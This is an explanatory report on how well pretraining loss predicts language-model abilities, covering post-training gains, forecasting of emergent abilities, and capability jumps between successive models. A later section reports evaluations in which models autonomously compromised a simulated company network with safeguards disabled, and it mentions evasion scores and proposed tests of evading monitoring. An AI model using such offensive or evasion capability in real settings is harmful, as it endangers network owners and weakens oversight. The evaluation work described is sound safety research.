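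Training a model on practice exam questions barely changes its average loss. Suppose that exam questions make up one token in 1,000 of some held-out text, and that this training lowers the model's loss on those tokens by 1.0. Its average loss falls by only 0.001. If the held-out text is computer code, the training may not affect the measured loss at all. Two models can therefore have the same loss even though one scores far above chance on an exam and the other does not.

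Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same data mixture, so unequal practice cannot explain why the models agreed with one another. But it could explain why the threshold was at a loss of 2.2. With more exam questions and worked solutions in the training text, the models might have started to improve at a higher loss, or might have shown no flat stretch. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a small Qwen model is consistent with this, because the share of exam questions in the training text determined how many copies learned to answer in the required form.

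Earlier studies had disagreed about how well loss predicts ability when the training text changes. Xia and colleagues discuss one which found that models trained on different texts did not always perform better when their perplexity was lower, but they note that it covered only four tasks and a few checkpoints. They expect the relationship to be less clear between model families that differ in data or network design. Du and colleagues similarly warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text, so 2.2 is not a general constant. It is close to the 2.08 at which the OPT models began to improve on tasks with sudden gains, but this could easily be a coincidence.

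### Kaplan's comparison of models with the same loss

Post-training creates much larger differences. Pachocki had proposed limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December 2026. The reply included Anthropic's loss curve since the first Claude model and compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

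| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict code equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public version rose at a rate of 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared, so the gap equals about 13 months of progress at that rate. Using Anthropic's version does not affect the comparison much, at least for the reasoning models. The public version scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

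OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before it answers. The 15.5 points therefore reflect both this training and the extra computation o1 uses on each answer, neither of which changes the base model's loss.

GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so GPT-4o is the fairer comparison. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. The lower loss probably explains some of that gain, but it may not explain all of it, because OpenAI had nine more months to improve its post-training. GPT-4.5 still scored 12 points below o3. As Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, a limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

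Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4 and the more capable GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses too, but OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two, which makes their losses harder to compare. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 avoids this problem because OpenAI had already made the change by the time it released GPT-4o.

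Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal quotes him as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer with a low-loss base model can usually expect at least a certain level of ability, but cannot tell from the loss how much post-training will add.

According to oaoage, he objects to using loss as a limit because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by adjusting the training mix or test format, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". He would instead combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and estimates of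 how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Anthropic's latest results also include a case where loss and ability improved together. The company's loss curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Better post-training may also have raised the score, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the lower loss.

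### How fast open-weight models improve at a fixed loss

Comparing two or three models can show that post-training matters, but not how much it usually contributes. Ivanov estimated that contribution for open-weight models, whose base models anyone can download and test.

The analysis covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They were all the reasoning models with a public capability score and an available base model, except one that was too large for Ivanov's machine. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted this formula:

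capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c gives the yearly rise in score among models whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best score among open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so scores at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Simple changes to the method had little effect on the estimate. More drastic ones, such as using models from a single developer, moved it further, but the error bars always included 52%.

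The 52% includes more than post-training. It covers everything that improved over time without showing up in the loss, including practice on test-like material during pretraining. Measurement error could also inflate the figure. If the loss on a few datasets is an imperfect measure of pretraining quality, and pretraining has improved over time, some of that improvement will appear as an effect of release date. With 19 models, it is hard to separate the effects of loss and release date, because the two changed together.

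As a rough check, Epoch AI's data show that the best score overall rose by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6. This also suggests that reasoning training accounts for a large part of recent progress. But models without reasoning training still had other post-training, and developers had less reason to put their best work into those models.

The closed models in Kaplan's comparison improved faster at a fixed loss than Ivanov's estimate suggests. Scores rose by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, and by about 15 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet. Both periods include the companies' first reasoning models, while every model in Ivanov's sample already had reasoning training. The move to reasoning may have brought a large one-time gain, followed by slower improvement.

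Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. If it does, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, because the other half of that progress would continue. The slowdown could be smaller if developers responded by putting more effort into post-training.

### What loss fixes and what post-training adds

When models share their training data, tokenizer and design, loss is a good guide to what the base models can do, and knowing their size adds little. Loss also reflects progress in training methods better than training compute does. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A count of operations would miss the better methods that made this possible, but the loss curve includes their effect on pretraining.

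Loss does not determine what a finished model can do. Changes to the training mix can change individual abilities without changing the average, and post-training can raise a capability score by more than 20 points with almost no change in loss. Even the lower bound is only a tendency, because a developer can lower the loss by training on more code like the test set.

Loss may still influence which tasks a model can learn through post-training. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, so the same post-training may help a strong base model more than a weak one. Ivanov's formula treats the gains as additive, so a year of progress outside pretraining adds the same 6.9 points at any loss. A better test would apply identical reinforcement learning to several base models from one family that differ only in loss, and compare how much each gained.

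This could reconcile the GPT-4o and o1 comparison with Pachocki's view that other techniques harness what pretraining provides. o1 could do things that GPT-4o could not, although their base models predicted text equally well. The same reinforcement learning might have achieved much less with a base model as weak as GPT-3.5's. We can't tell from the published figures, because they include no model with GPT-3.5's loss and o1's post-training.

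### Why losses from different companies are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Kaplan therefore warns against comparing the heights of the two curves, and oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable. Two reasons are the differences in tokenizers and codebases.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.05 on boilerplate (standard code that programmers repeat with little change) and 1.20 on everything else. If boilerplate makes up 30% of one company's test set, the model's average loss on that set is 0.855. If it makes up 50% of another company's, the same model's average loss is 0.625. The 0.23 difference is about as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to the OpenAI model that reached 0.76.

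The slopes are not strictly comparable either. If a new model cuts the loss on the harder code by 10%, the average falls by 0.084 on the first test set and by 0.060 on the second. The company using the first test set would seem to be improving 40% faster, although the model is the same. The timing of a change in slope is more informative, because it does not depend on how much boilerplate the test set contains.

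Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on one public text and adjusting for the size of their vocabularies. Developers might train on that text, which would make their models look better than they are. Ivanov avoided this by using only text written after the training data for every model in the sample had been collected. For closed models, outsiders would also need access to the base models. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies to check such measurements.

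## Can the point at which a task becomes possible be predicted?

When models share the same training data and design, their loss is a good indicator of their general ability. Developers can often forecast a large model's loss from much smaller models, but they can't tell from that forecast when a model will first be able to do a particular task. Researchers have predicted average scores quite accurately, but their forecasts for single tasks have a mixed record, and few cover tasks that every existing model fails.

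### Why averages are easier to predict

Averaging cancels out much of the error in forecasts of individual tasks. If a forecaster's errors on 46 tasks are independent and typically about 10 percentage points, the error on the 46-task average is typically about 1.5 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

Averages also hide the point at which each task becomes achievable. Suppose 100 tasks each go from unachievable to straightforward at a different loss, evenly spaced between 1.00 and 0.80. The average score then rises by 5 percentage points for every 0.01 fall in loss. Someone could predict the second half of that line exactly from the first half without knowing which task would become straightforward next. Ivanov's formula, which accounts for 90% of the variation in capability scores among 19 open-weight models, describes an average of this kind.

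Some researchers include unpredictability in the definition of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes a longer version of Wei and colleagues' definition, which adds that extrapolating a scaling law from small models would not have directly predicted the ability. Under that definition, whether an ability counts as emergent depends partly on how good forecasting methods are.

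### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model writes a Python function for each one, and automatic tests check it. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its results, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The forecasters used a power law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = a × C^−k

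C is the computing power used in training, and a and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. In an invented example of such a forecast, each tenfold increase in computing power halves −ln(pass rate) for a single problem.

| Computing power (large model = 1) | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 6.4 | 0.2% |
| 1/10,000 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1 (forecast) | 0.2 | 82% |

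Suppose that, above 1/1,000, each tenfold increase cuts the value by 40% instead of 50%. The large model's pass rate is then 71%, not very far from the forecast. But the pass rate reaches 50% at 43 times the computing power of the third model, rather than the 16 times the forecaster expected. Predicting a finished model's score is therefore easier than predicting where a task becomes possible.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) graphs the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

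OpenAI left out the hardest problems because the method needs several smaller models whose pass rates are high enough to measure. Those were the problems that GPT-4 might have been the first to solve, so the forecast shows that OpenAI could predict how a weak ability would strengthen, but it doesn't test whether OpenAI could predict an ability that smaller models seemed to lack.

On another task, the trend among earlier models was misleading. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. The bet loses $88 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the player happens to win. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the solved examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost. A model can therefore wrongly learn that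 winning makes a bet right. Larger models did worse on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, even though OpenAI had accurately forecast the model's loss.

### Predicting loss first and accuracy second

Many later methods make the forecast in two steps. Researchers first use a scaling law to predict a large model's loss from its size and amount of training data. They then convert the loss into a score using a curve fitted to small models, such as

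score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants for the task. This works better than predicting the score directly from computing power, because models with the same loss tend to have similar scores even if they differ in size.

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues used this approach to predict the average error rate over a set of tasks for models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, from experiments that used a twentieth of the computing power. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues predicted performance on individual tasks. Training their small models took about 1% of the computing power used for the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions were within two percentage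 points for both targets. On four others, they were off by about seven points on average.

Predicting a task's score from loss fails if every small model is still on the flat part of the curve. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on the MMLU exam stayed at 25% until loss fell to about 2.2. A curve fitted only to models with higher losses would have predicted 25% for every future model.

The first step can also fail. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law was visible but extrapolated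 poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. They warn that even then, extrapolation compounds small errors.

Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can say beforehand what those abilities will be. If so, researchers can find out which abilities come with a given loss by training a small model for longer until it reaches that loss. But under the Chinchilla law, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can never get below a loss of about 2.00, however much text it is trained on, while one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens reaches 1.94. The method can therefore explain abilities that large models already have, but it can't show which abilities will appear at losses no model has reached yet.

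### Forecasts from existing models

Training even small models costs money, so some researchers use published results instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using about 100 public models from many developers. It has three steps:

1. Summarise each model's scores on standard benchmarks with a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models.
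2. Assume that developers differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into these general abilities, but that the abilities relate to success on a new task in the same way for every model.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to weaker models' results on the new task and use it to predict the results of stronger ones.

Several abilities that had been called emergent followed smooth curves of this kind. The method also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, using only their scores on simpler tests. But the stronger models already existed, and the researchers were predicting results they had set aside.

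Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, came closer to a real forecast by fitting curves to models from one period and checking them on models from the next. They used thousands of open-weight models, most of them post-trained. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should not exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, that score was 42% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

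On four benchmarks, the share of later models that stayed within the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a two-point error can mean that twice as many new models exceed the boundary as intended, 4% instead of 2%. A single boundary that ignored computing power had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curves. Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only over amounts of computing power that the earlier models had covered, so they tested whether the relationship lasted over time, but not whether it extended to larger models.

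The boundary for mathematics kept moving up, and the one for following instructions moved less. In both areas, base models scored well below the best post-trained models, while on tests of knowledge they came close. The forecasts were therefore least reliable for the tasks that post-training improves most, and much of the recent progress in frontier models has come from post-training. Outsiders would struggle to repeat this test on closed models because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

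### Seeing a crossing before it happens

Forecasters need a measurable sign of progress to predict when later models will succeed at a task that the current model fails. PassUntil, which samples answers until one is correct, provides this sign if answers can be checked reliably and the model succeeds at least very rarely.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Snell and colleagues, describes a way to predict when models will begin to beat chance at a task. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that this allows weaker models to beat chance, and that with more examples, even weaker models can. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded where each group began to beat chance, and extrapolated to predict where models with almost no task-specific training would do so.

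Suppose that models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples start to beat chance when their loss falls to 2.5, and models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples start at 2.4. If each tenfold cut in examples lowers this threshold by another 0.1, a model that sees only ten examples in its prompt should start to beat chance at a loss of about 2.2. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.3 and still scores at chance could then predict that reducing the loss by about 0.1 more would bring it to the threshold.

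Snell and colleagues tried this on four established tests, including MMLU and the mathematics word problems of GSM8K. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models with up to four times as much training compute would beat chance. This is the most direct evidence that the point at which a task becomes possible can be predicted while ordinary scores are still flat. However, the range is short. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much training compute as the next largest, so a fourfold forecast from the smaller model would not have reached it.

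Changes inside a network can also be a sign of progress. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested this on 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Induction heads depend on another component, which forms earlier and records the preceding token. The time at which this component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the 30 networks acquired induction heads. It typically gave 975 steps of warning, about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

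The study also used an artificial language in which recording the preceding token was useful for another reason. The simple rule then gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not develop the ability. Adding a second sign of the mechanism eliminated the false alarms. To do the same for a frontier model, researchers would need to know which mechanism an ability depends on, and they usually don't know this for the abilities that distinguish one generation from the last.

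### How little one gain reveals about the next

People without access to a model's internals might try to predict this point by looking at which tasks are improving fastest. A 2022 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, tested whether this works by comparing each task's gain from a small model to a medium one with its gain from the medium model to a large one. If some tasks are easier to learn than others, a big first gain should usually precede a big second gain.

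For DeepMind's Gopher, the correlation between a task's improvement from one model size to the next and its improvement at the following step was close to zero, both on BIG-Bench and on the separate subjects in MMLU. Gains from smaller models to Gopher also did not predict gains from Gopher to the later Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, the improvement from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the improvement from 62 billion to 540 billion.

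Readers objected that scores on single tasks are noisy, since many of them have only about 100 questions. The author replied that noise alone should make the correlation negative. If the medium model gets lucky and scores five points too high, the first gain is five points too large and the second five points too small. In symbols,

observed covariance = covariance of the true gains − variance of the noise in the medium model's score

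The two terms could easily be of similar size, although it has been considered unlikely that they would cancel each time. On 100 questions with a success rate of 50%, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of five points, so the noise variance is 25. If the true gains have a standard deviation of seven points and a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 24.5. The observed correlation would then be almost zero, even though real progress on a task was moderately predictable.

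The S-shaped curve of success rates also makes prediction harder. A forecaster needs to know the current score as well as the latest gain, because a rise from 2% to 12% may come just before a much larger one, while a rise from 88% to 98% leaves only two points to gain. One reader tried to predict Chinchilla's MMLU results from the scores of all three smaller models and accounted for only 8% of the variation, compared with 7% using the second-largest model alone. This is unsurprising because the smaller models were close to guessing.

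The post shows that published scores from three or four widely spaced models were a poor basis for predicting performance on individual tasks. These data aren't enough to settle the broader question in its title.

### How wrong options spoil a forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because a model's score on a question depends on how the probability of the right option compares with the probabilities of a few particular wrong ones, so predicting the right option's probability is not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues examined this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

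Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a larger model will give the right option, A, a probability of 10%, up from 2%. The loss on that answer falls from 3.91 to 2.30. The table shows two possible outcomes. The probabilities do not add up to 100% because the model also gives some probability to tokens other than the options.

| | A (right) | B | C | D | A's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
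| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 40% | Right |
| Larger model, first outcome | 10% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 50% | Right |
| Larger model, second outcome | 10% | 12% | 2% | 1% | 40% | Wrong |

In the second outcome, the larger model assigns substantial probability to both A and B, but slightly more to B. It is five times as likely as the smaller model to produce the right answer, but it now gets no credit. A forecast of A's probability could not have distinguished the two outcomes.

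Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Computing power correlated most strongly with the raw log-probability of the right answer, and the correlation weakened with each step in converting that log-probability into a score. They suggest that researchers might also fit scaling laws to the probabilities of the wrong options. That would help with multiple-choice tests, but open-ended tasks have too many possible wrong answers to track.

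### How often scaling laws for tasks hold

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the experiments of Gadre and colleagues, who had accurately predicted average performance across tasks. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the usual formula. On the others, larger models did worse, scores changed direction, results were too noisy, there was no trend, or accuracy rose suddenly in an S-shaped curve. A forecast of the average can therefore be accurate even when the formula fits many of the individual tasks badly.

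The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text and other material, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending to a passage, the two groups had the same scores at the same loss on C4. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored far higher at the same loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which group scored higher at a given loss. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so the point on its scale at which an ability appears may depend partly on that choice.

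Performance on the same task can follow different patterns in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance improved smoothly in one set of experiments but not in another, which used fewer answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too close together, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses.

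The 39% measures how well a formula fitted, not how far its predictions missed, so it is not the chance that a forecast for a frontier model will succeed. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so many probably scored near chance on the harder tasks. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods could make such laws more reliable. For now, a forecaster has to check that a trend exists for each task before extending it.

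### Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's loss scale

When OpenAI published a graph of model loss in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, responded that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the remark. An earlier online discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, makes the same complaint through an imagined conversation with someone who has found a straight line in a graph of loss. Asked at what loss a model could hack computers or learn from a few examples, this person has no idea, but offers to extend the line.

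OpenAI forecast both GPT-4's loss and its pass rate on most HumanEval problems from the same kind of small-scale runs. Together, the forecasts gave one coding score and the loss at which the model would reach it. But they covered a narrow range of short problems, many of which smaller models could sometimes solve.

The remark is much closer to the truth for the abilities that matter most. OpenAI's staff noticed that models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76, but they had not predicted that figure. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not say what they will be.

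Outsiders had little chance to do better because OpenAI had not published the scale, so the lack of forecasts is weak evidence that forecasting is impossible. There may also be no single loss at which a task becomes possible. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different abilities, so a forecast that gives a loss without describing the post-training is incomplete.

Predicting the date is harder still, because the forecaster also has to know how fast loss will fall, and that rate can change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. Forecasters can also misjudge the speed of progress on benchmarks. In Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 competition, they expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%.

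### What a fair test would require

A forecaster can easily seem right if the terms are vague or the tasks are chosen after the new model is tested. The table lists what a forecast must specify beforehand, with an invented example.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 mathematics problems that no current model has solved in 1,000 attempts |
| Scoring | A proof checker accepts the complete proof |
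| Model | The developer's first model with a loss below 0.72 on a named text |
| Post-training | The same reinforcement learning method and computing budget as for the previous model |
| Effort | 1,000 attempts per problem, with no human hints |
| Crossing | At least 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed |
| Forecast | A separate probability for each problem |

The tasks should include some that existing models never solve, because OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast left such problems out. The number of attempts has to be fixed because a model with a 0.1% success rate will probably fail a single attempt but probably succeed at least once in 1,000. If the developer changes its post-training, the test can still go ahead, but a failed prediction would no longer show that the link between loss and ability was wrong.

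Forecasters need to give each problem its own probability to show whether they can predict which tasks will become solvable, rather than just how many. If 6 of the 20 problems cross the threshold, someone who gave every problem a 30% chance would have predicted the total exactly, with an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who gave those six a 70% chance and the other 14 a 15% chance would have an error of 0.04. Both expected about six successes, but only the second knew much about which problems would become solvable. With so few problems, luck could still produce a good score, so the test would need repeating on several models.

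Developers have the best information for forecasting when a task will become possible, but they have commercial reasons to keep their forecasts private. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its forecast, which is a short string computed from the document. If the document is suitably prepared, the string reveals nothing useful about its contents, but any change to the document would produce a different string. After the release, the developer would publish the forecast, and anyone could check that it matched the string.

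## Do successive models show jumps on demanding real tasks?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In tests against an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra succeeded every time at one demanding task that Sol never completed, but it did only a few points better on several other tests. Scores that cover hundreds of varied tasks have mostly risen in smaller steps, though some increases have been large.

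### A network that Sol never broke into

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and whose designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

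Sol failed every attempt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. No human helped the models.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show that the public version could break into a real company. The error made the network easier than AISI intended, but it cannot explain the difference between the models if Sol had the same head start.

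These runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they are enough to show a large change. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed 11 times in a row only about 5% of the time. If Sol also made 12 attempts, a true rate of 22% would have produced no successes about 5% of the time. The real change was therefore very probably larger than a rise from 22% to 76%.

Progress on The Last Ones was more gradual. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. AISI's published comparison on Zero Energy includes no model between Sol and Astra. An intermediate model might have succeeded some of the time, just as a GPT-3 between the two largest sizes might have got half of its sums right.

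### The same two models on other tests

The security company Irregular also tested both models, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports fairly small differences on short, isolated challenges. Outside security, the software company MindStudio gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long command-line tasks. Futurum Group's *GPT-6 Astra Sharpens Cross-File Bug Detection at a 2.5× Price* reports how many bugs each model found when reviewing code. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives both models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

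| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Bugs found, reviews that span several files | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Bugs found, all reviews | 59.0% | 61.3% |
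| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |

Compounding could explain how small gains on short challenges led to a large one on Zero Energy. An attack with 32 independent steps would succeed 0.6% of the time if each step had an 85% chance of success, 14% of the time at 94%, and always at 100%. This is only an illustration, because the challenges are not the actual steps of the Zero Energy attack. The evasion result also matters, because a network without defenders does not test whether a model can avoid being caught. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

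The four-point rise on Epoch's index equals about three and a half months of progress at the rate Epoch measured, 14 points a year. Someone who looked only at the index would not have guessed that Astra could do something Sol had never done.

A model's index score can also change when the model does not. Improvado, a marketing software company, wrote that Astra scored 53 on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists a score of 57, probably because Artificial Analysis has revised the tests that make up the index. Comparing one model's old score with another's current score could therefore show a gain that never happened.

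### Why one task flips while an average climbs

A simple model of difficulty explains how the same improvement can look like a jump on one test and a small step on another. Put models and tasks on a single scale, with a for a model's ability and d for a task's difficulty. The success rate then depends on the difference between them:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Its ability has to rise by 4.4 units for its success rate to go from 10% to 90%. The table shows three invented models, each three units better than the one before.

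| What the test contains | Ability 2 | Ability 5 | Ability 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task of difficulty 5 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Five tasks, all of difficulty 5 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Five tasks of difficulty −5, 0, 5, 10 and 15 | 39% | 50% | 61% |

The average over the varied tasks rises by only 11 or 12 points each time, because three extra units of ability take a model across only a small part of the range. If difficulties are spread evenly over a wide range,

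gain in average score ≈ gain in ability / width of the range

Tasks of similar difficulty become achievable together, so a test made of them behaves like a single task. AISI's 12 runs were all on one network, so the result shows that Astra's ability passed the difficulty of that network. A capability index behaves like a test with tasks of varied difficulty and changes much less.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a related method to estimate how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, so a modest gain in ability could bring tasks across that whole range within reach at about the same time. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier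 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A single ability score is still too simple. In the formula, a gain in ability raises the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)) for success rate s, by the same amount on every task. From Sol to Astra, the log-odds rose by about 0.4 on bugs that span several files and probably by more than 2.4 on Zero Energy. Averaging over bugs of different difficulty could explain some of that gap, but Astra probably also improved more at cyberattacks than at reviewing code. Astra's scores are similarly uneven in Lee's breakdown. It scores 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index and 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

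### A programmer's three inflection points

Evidence of jumps also comes from outside benchmarks. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) describes three occasions when new models changed what he could do with them.

The first jump came in November 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. Before then, Willison had to correct Anthropic's coding agent so often that it did not clearly save time, so he did not use it every day. With Opus 4.5, the first result was generally right. According to Anthropic's announcement, testers found that tasks that had been "near-impossible" for Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now within reach.

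The second came with Claude Fable 5, in June and July 2026. Willison found that if he defined a goal and supplied the right tools, the model would keep trying things until it solved the problem. When he asked it to fix a display fault in a web browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots to see the fault. Later models of this class used five microphones to locate the source of a beep in a room full of boxes to within about 40 centimetres.

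In September and October, models became good at three-dimensional modelling and designing games. In August, Fable 5 had built Willison a game that played poorly. In October, he told Opus 5.5 to make a different game much more fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. He is undecided whether Fable 5.2 marks a fourth inflection point or is another incremental improvement.

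Willison is an experienced programmer who tries most new models, so his account is informative about his own work. But he did not give old and new models the same tasks under the same conditions, and he chose the turning points afterwards. The December holidays also gave many programmers time to learn the new tools, which may have made the first change seem more sudden. His everyday coding problems may be fairly similar in difficulty. If so, the logistic model predicts that a modest improvement would make many of them achievable at the same time.

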